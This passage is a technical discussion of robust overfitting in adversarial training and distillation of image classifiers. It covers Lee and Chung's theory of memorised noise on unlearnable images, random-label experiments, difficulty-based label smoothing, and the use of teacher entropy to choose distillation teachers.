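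The unlearnable images still contribute a gradient. The student's output on them starts near zero, so it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.5. As in ordinary cross-entropy training, the gradient on the output is the predicted probability minus the target, p − t, so a target near 1 leaves a residual of about 0.5. The student cannot detect v, so it can reduce this residual only through the noise patches, not the signal patch.

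Let n be one filter's response to one noise patch, with its sign chosen so that a positive n favours the annotated class. If we ignore the small overlaps between noise patches, which the proof bounds, each training step raises n by

(3η‖x‖²/N) × (t − p) × n²

Here η is the learning rate, ‖x‖ is the length of the noise patch, N is the number of training images, and t and p are the target and predicted probabilities of the annotated class. The n² comes from differentiating the cube and makes growth slow at first, then very fast. With a constant residual, the first doubling of n takes half the total time. The student learns u sooner because all the learnable images share that feature, whereas each noise pattern occurs in only one image.

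A confident teacher's target is so close to 1 that it gives almost the same gradient as a one-hot label, so the student memorises noise just as it would with one-hot labels. When the teacher is uncertain, its target t is 0.5, and the residual between t and the student's probability p starts near zero. If noise raises p above 0.5, the residual changes sign and the gradient pushes p back down.

Memorising one image's noise harms the student on other images because the pattern becomes part of its weights. New images rarely contain the pattern, so the student still classifies them correctly when nobody attacks them. But an attacker can add a little of the pattern to a new image's noise patches and outweigh u.

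Lee and Chung found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Of the test images, 10.21% were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.30% changed the other way. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the newly vulnerable images correctly without an attack, but almost none under an attack at ε = 8/255.

### Assumptions that matter

The theorems depend on conditions that real training does not meet:

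- **The student's blindness is built in.** The theorems show what follows if a student cannot represent v. They do not show that a real network has such a limit.
- **The training attack changes only the signal patch, while the test attack can change every patch.** Lee and Chung took this restriction from *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023). They argue that if distillation fails even in this idealised setting, the teacher's supervision must be at fault. But a training attack on the noise patches would also discourage the student from relying on them, so the restriction may make memorisation easier.
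- **The dimension is enormous.** Each patch needs at least roughly N² values. With 50,000 images that would be 2.5 billion, compared with 3,072 in a whole CIFAR-10 image.
- **Unlearnable images are very rare.** Their number can grow only as fast as log d. For ResNet-18 they make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10.
- **Teachers are at one of two extremes.** On an unlearnable image, the teacher is either exactly undecided or almost completely certain. The theorems do not cover a teacher that gives the correct class 0.7.

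Lee and Chung also simulated the model with 200 images, four patches per image and 100 values per patch, far below the dimension the proof requires. With one-hot labels or the confident teacher, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed as the share of unlearnable images grew. With the uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed high. The mechanism therefore does not seem to need such a large dimension, although the simulated student still could not detect v.

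### The random-label test

If a network only memorises the unlearnable images, their labels should not need to be right. To check this on real images, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of only ResNet-18's unlearnable CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD training. The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the original labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy.

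Lee and colleagues, a different group, found much the same. Giving random labels to the 5,000 hardest images left robust accuracy about the same, while giving them to the 5,000 easiest made it decline throughout training. Clean accuracy fell in both cases, so the correct labels of hard images teach the network something, even if it does not help against attacks.

Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Removing hard images stopped helping beyond about a fifth of the training set.

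### Label noise or memorisation?

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already attributed robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels. Dong and colleagues put more emphasis on the labels being wrong for the attacked images. The two explanations overlap, because a large network fits wrong labels by memorising them, but they differ on whether robust overfitting depends on the labels being wrong.

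The random-label test suggests that wrong labels are not the main cause of the overfitting. In Dong and colleagues' simple case, the attack makes about a tenth of the labels wrong, which would be about 520 of ResNet-18's 5,217 unlearnable images. Random labels from ten equally common classes would make about 4,700 of them wrong. If wrong labels were the main cause, nine times as many should have caused noticeably more overfitting.

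The best reply is that the original labels were already close to useless. Implicit label noise should be worst on ambiguous images and increase with ε. The unlearnable set also grows with ε, from 38 images at 2/255 to 7,865 at 10/255 for ResNet-18. If an attack leaves these images looking like no particular class, shuffling their labels only replaces one set of nearly random labels with another. A random one-hot label is also as overconfident as the original.

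This reply works only for implicit label noise, not for annotation noise. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Standard training reached 77.60% clean accuracy, compared with 78.46% when trained on the 10,000 easiest. Most of the hard images must therefore have had correct and informative labels. Adversarial training on the same hard images reached only 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the robust accuracy is worse than guessing.

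Showing people the attacked versions of the unlearnable images would help settle the question, but neither group did this. If people still saw a cat, the target should be a confident "cat" under the label-noise explanation, but an uncertain one under the memorisation explanation if the student cannot learn the image. The 2025 comparison of teachers favours an uncertain target, since the ineffective teachers classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly. This is not conclusive, because a teacher can pick the right class and still be more certain than the image justifies.

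Memorisation therefore better explains how the damage happens, though implicit label noise may still help determine which images the student cannot learn.

### What mixing does to an unlearnable image

The theorems cover one-hot labels alone and the teacher's output alone, but not a mixture of the two. What follows is inferred from the update rule for n, and Lee and Chung did not prove it.

Suppose the teacher gives the annotated class a probability of 0.5 on an unlearnable image. The mixed target for that class is then 0.5α + (1 − α), or 1 − α/2. If the student also starts at 0.5, its initial residual is (1 − α)/2, compared with 1/2 under the one-hot label. Giving the ground-truth label a weight of 1 − α therefore restores that fraction of the one-hot residual, and memorisation should take about 1/(1 − α) times as long as with the one-hot label alone.

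| α | Target for the annotated class | Starting residual | Time to memorise, relative to one-hot | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | No steady growth | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | Infinite |

The mixed target still has a finite optimal margin, but this may give little protection against memorisation. The output is a sum of cubes, so a single noise response must reach 0.74 at α = 0.8, or 1.03 at α = 0.5, to supply the whole margin. In the theorems, a response of roughly this size counts as memorised. Mixing therefore probably delays memorisation in this model without preventing it. The harm would appear in a long training run, though a short one might end before it does. This fits the 2025 blending experiment, in which overfitting tended to increase with the label's share.

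The same reasoning suggests using a high α on unlearnable images, where the label causes memorisation, and a lower α elsewhere. Lee and colleagues tested a related idea without a teacher. They smoothed labels more for harder images and not at all for the easiest, then compared this with uniform smoothing of the same average strength. The table shows robust accuracy after PGD training, measured with adaptive auto attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

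| Dataset | One-hot | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Smoothing by difficulty did best on all four datasets, so it matters which images get the softer labels. In a separate 200-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, this method reached 53.98%, slightly above the 53.49% from Chen and colleagues' combination of self-teachers and weight averaging. None of these figures has an error bar.

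ADR's correction to α probably does the opposite, because its teacher's prediction is likely to differ from the label on many unlearnable images. This may be one reason ADR students still overfit.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

To test the theory on real images, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets from images that ResNet-18 could learn and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the unlearnable share rose, robust test accuracy fell with one-hot labels and with the confident WRN-28-10 teacher. It stayed stable with the less confident LTD teacher, even at 20%. The LTD-taught student's robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that it did not fit some of the unlearnable images.

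They also changed the perturbation limit, which changes the number of unlearnable images. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students, with each teacher's average entropy on the unlearnable images in brackets.

| ε | Unlearnable images | LTD WRN-34-10 (1.91) | WRN-70-16 (1.58) | WRN-94-16 (0.87) | WRN-28-10 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
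| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

At ε = 4/255 and above, teachers with higher entropy always produced more robust students. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, the difference between the best and worst students shrank to about 2 points. The theory predicts this smaller difference, although a smaller ε also makes the task easier in other ways.

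Lee and Chung use this result to choose teachers. Training 60 models takes a lot of compute, so they approximate the unlearnable set with the images that a single PGD-trained model misclassifies at its best epoch. They attack those images using that model and average the entropy of each candidate teacher's output. Across a wide range of public CIFAR-10 models, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy correlated weakly or negatively with the student's.

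The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. This comparison used averaged results from tests of ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM with two teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's late drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, trained on 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% | 0.059 | 40.68% | 7.23 |
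| WRN-34-20, trained with LTD | 57.71% | 1.882 | 50.59% | 0.53 |

Early stopping would remove only part of the difference. Under twenty-step PGD, the students finished with average accuracies of 42.46% and 54.97%. Adding back the late drops gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, which are still almost 6 points apart.

Choosing a teacher for its high entropy on images the student cannot learn robustly makes sense only if the teacher is accurate on the learnable ones. An untrained network has nearly the highest possible entropy on every image and teaches the student nothing. Lee and Chung compared this entropy with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy as predictors of the student's robustness, but not with the teacher's entropy over all training images, which might predict it equally well. They also did not test whether raising a confident teacher's temperature would make it a good teacher.
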